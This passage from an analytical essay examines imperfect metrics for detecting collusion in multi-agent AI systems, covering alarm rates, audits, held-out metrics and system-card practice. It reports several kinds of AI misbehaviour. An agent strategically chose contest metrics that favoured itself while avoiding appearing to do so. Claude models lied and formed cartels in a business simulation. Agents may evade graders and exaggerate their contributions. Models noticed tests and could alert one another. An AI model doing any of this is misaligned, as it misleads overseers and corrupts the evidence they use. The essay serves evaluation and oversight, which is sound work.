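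When deciding whether to lower the cut-off, the operator should consider whether the additional alarms are worth having, because the share of all alarms that are true can be misleading. At the low cut-off, 4.7% of alarms are true, which is above the 3.8% needed when a miss costs \$50,000, yet the medium cut-off is cheaper. Moving from medium to low flags 8 more colluding groups and 1,485 more honest ones, so only 0.5% of the additional alarms are true.

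### When a second metric helps

Suppose the operator runs a second metric on the 585 groups flagged by the first, with the same error rates and independent mistakes. It would flag 81 of the 90 colluding groups and about 25 of the 495 honest ones, so 77% of the remaining alarms would be true, but the operator would now miss 19 colluding groups instead of 10.

The improvement comes almost entirely from the two metrics raising false alarms independently on honest groups. If a shared cost feed makes honest sellers' prices move together, two metrics based on price movements will tend to flag the same sellers. If the second metric also flagged half of the first metric's false alarms, only about 25% of the remaining alarms would be true. If it flagged all of them, it would add nothing. A useful second metric therefore uses evidence with different weaknesses, such as whether a seller's prices still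 follow its rivals' when the seller cannot see those prices.

An operator who worries more about missing collusion than about false alarms can instead act when either metric raises an alarm. If the metrics' errors are independent, this detects 99% of colluding groups, but the false alarm rate nearly doubles to 9.75%, and only 9% of alarms are for groups that are colluding.

### What happens once a score has consequences

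When a company picks the set-up with the best score, that score tends to overstate how good the set-up is, even if no agent responds to being scored. Suppose the company tries 20 prompts, and 20% of messages are deferential with each. If each measurement has a standard error of 3 percentage points, the lowest of the 20 scores will be about 14% on average. The company would think it had found a much better prompt, although all 20 are equally good. New runs with the chosen prompt would reveal the mistake.

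Developers might train agents using a language model that grades them for collusion and penalises what it finds. Anderson argues that this will fail if collusion still earns a high reward, because training then favours agents that collude in ways the grader misses. The score could then improve without any change in behaviour. He also expects that rewarding agents for their apparent contribution to a group would lead them to exaggerate it, or to hide their work so that others can't take credit. These are predictions, since this kind of training is only beginning, but either effect would make a metric based on messages or authorship less reliable.

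Groups can also earn a good score in ways the test's designers did not intend. In a correction to its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that a closer check had found 11 "unintended solutions" in a multi-agent test of finding information on the web. When Anthropic reran those questions without the leaks, the agents still answered 8 of the 11 correctly. The overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%, but the check was needed to establish that the effect was so small.

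An agent can also influence which metric people or other agents use. In several episodes of Anthropic's conflicting-migration experiment, Mythos 5 agents agreed to settle their dispute over the programming language with a performance contest between their versions. The agent working in Rust reasoned privately that Rust would probably win the contest, and looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It reminded itself not to be seen "metric shopping". The agents working in Go and TypeScript lost and handed over the program.

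Rust programs usually run fast, so the contest results may have been accurate, and no agent needed to falsify them. But the results were irrelevant to the users' requests, and the losing agents abandoned their instructions because of them. In the same reasoning trace, the agent also called the proposal "genuinely principled", and a contest is clearly better than sabotage. The example is good evidence that an agent can choose a metric strategically, but Anthropic does not report how often this happened.

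An outside observer with records of many contests could look for such strategic choices by checking how often the proposer wins. Rust may win most speed tests whoever proposes them, so the observer would compare Rust's win rate in contests the Rust agent proposed with its win rate in contests the other agents proposed. If Rust wins 90% of the contests its own agent proposed and 50% of the others, the choice of measures probably affects who wins.

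### Ways to limit gaming

A held-out metric is one that the developer never uses for training or for choosing between set-ups. If the usual score improves and the held-out one does not, the improvement is probably not real. But a developer who rejects every set-up that fails the held-out test is selecting on that test too, so it becomes less reliable over time. Peh and colleagues describe a similar problem with exams, where a question that circulates among candidates no longer measures what it did. Exam providers therefore keep the questions secret, but publish what a test covers and the evidence for its validity. Secrecy is a problem when the score decides whether a firm may operate, because the firm can't check that it complies or challenge a mistake.

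In a direct audit, people examine complete records of selected groups. Audits are harder to game than a metric because the auditor can follow up anything unusual. They work well for checking alarms, but much less well for finding rare cases that the metric missed. In the earlier example, 10 colluding groups remain among the 9,415 without an alarm. Auditing 50 of these at random would have a 5% chance of finding at least one, and a 95% chance would require about 2,400 audits. Planting groups that are known to collude and counting how many the metric detects takes less work, but this only shows how well the metric detects the kind of collusion that someone thought to plant.

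Developers can also remove the cause of a behaviour instead of penalising its signs. Claude models in the business simulation Vending Bench Arena lied, formed cartels and refused refunds. Anderson reports that Anthropic attributed this to business training and to training against hostile agents. The report adds that the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left out both kinds of training for Opus 4.8. Removing the cause creates less pressure to hide the behaviour than a penalty would, but developers must first know the cause.

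### Current practice

Anderson is broadly right that system cards contain very few multi-agent evaluations, although his list of exceptions is incomplete. The Opus 4.6 card already included the multi-agent web search test. That test and those in Anthropic's Opus 5 card measure capability, meaning how much agents accomplish together. They do not measure whether agents collude, conform or sabotage one another, the subject of most of his argument.

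Anthropic published the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card six days after Anderson's essay. Its multi-agent section is in the chapter on capabilities, and no heading in the chapters on alignment and agentic safety refers to interaction between agents. The card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Mowshowitz's commentary lists "The Anti-Swarm" among its alignment tests, which suggests that Anthropic has begun to treat group behaviour as a question of alignment as well as capability.

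The risk thresholds summarised in the September card apply to single models. For example, the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons depend on whether the model could help someone with basic training to make a known weapon, or replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. A threshold for groups would also have to specify the number of agents, the models they run on and how they can communicate.

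The most detailed practical advice comes from Australia's Gradient Institute, where Reid and colleagues wrote their guide for organisations that control all of their own agents. They recommend four stages of testing:

1. simulations of simplified situations;
2. sandboxed tests with realistic constraints but no connection to the outside world;
3. a small pilot in real use, with extra safeguards and human oversight;
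4. full deployment with monitoring.

If results disagree with those from an earlier stage, the organisation should investigate before starting the next one. For the coding swarm, the stages could be simulating 80 agents, running 80 in a sandbox, and then using 20 and later 40 on real projects. Reid and colleagues warn that the closer supervision in a pilot can hide coordination problems that appear once people supervise less. They also advise testing agents exactly as the organisation will deploy them, because a reworded prompt or a new tool in effect makes a different agent.

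Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate $p$ by a safety factor $n$ to allow for the gap between simulation and real use. If 2% of simulated runs fail and the factor is 5, the organisation should plan for a 10% failure rate. This doesn't work when no simulated run fails, because the result is zero whatever the factor. It would be better to multiply the highest failure rate compatible with the data. Zero failures in 50 runs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, which a factor of 5 would raise to 30%. Choosing the factor remains a matter of judgment, because Reid and colleagues give no formula for it.

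Their guide deliberately stops before the last of Kane's inferences, covering how to identify and analyse risks but leaving each organisation to decide which risks are acceptable. The Australian government commissioned it, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) introduces it on a page with the same title, *Risk analysis techniques for governed LLM-based multiagent systems*. That page wrongly attributes the failures of multi-agent systems to "a lack of validity", which is a problem with tests rather than agents. An invalid test can lead an organisation to overlook agents' failures, but it doesn't cause them.

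### Early warning or false assurance?

People who favour acting on imperfect metrics can point to the calculation above. When a miss is 25 times as bad as a false alarm, a 4% chance of collusion is enough to act on, and even a crude metric can show that the chance is that high. Waiting for a well-validated metric also means having no warning in the meantime. Anderson argues that single-agent tests cannot show how a swarm would develop, and that developers underestimate the risk of many agents failing together. If that is right, developers would do better to measure the group roughly than to measure its members precisely.

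The opposing concern is that organisations will use weak metrics to justify what they already wanted to do. Reid and colleagues ask what happens if a benchmark misses the critical failures and its results are still used to justify deployment. Agents may also behave better because they suspect they are being tested. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. The institute concludes that test results are a weaker basis for policy than many current frameworks assume. The problem could be worse in groups, because one agent that suspects a test could tell the others. If each of 10 agents independently had a 29% chance of suspecting a test, at least one would do so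 in about 97% of runs.

Weak metrics are usually more useful for warning of a problem than for ruling one out. Suppose a metric detects 30% of colluding groups and raises false alarms for 5% of the rest. If 1% of groups collude, an alarm raises the probability of collusion to 5.7%, but no alarm lowers it only to 0.74%. An operator could reasonably respond to the alarm with a minor, reversible step, such as an audit or a temporary limit on the group's size, but the alarm is far too little evidence to accuse anyone.

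The company with the coding swarm therefore has to decide what to do if the metric raises no alarm. If it keeps the swarm at 10 agents until it has good evidence about larger groups, a weak metric can do little harm. If it enlarges the swarm unless an alarm goes off, and the metric misses 70% of cases, it will usually go ahead whether or not the swarm is safe.
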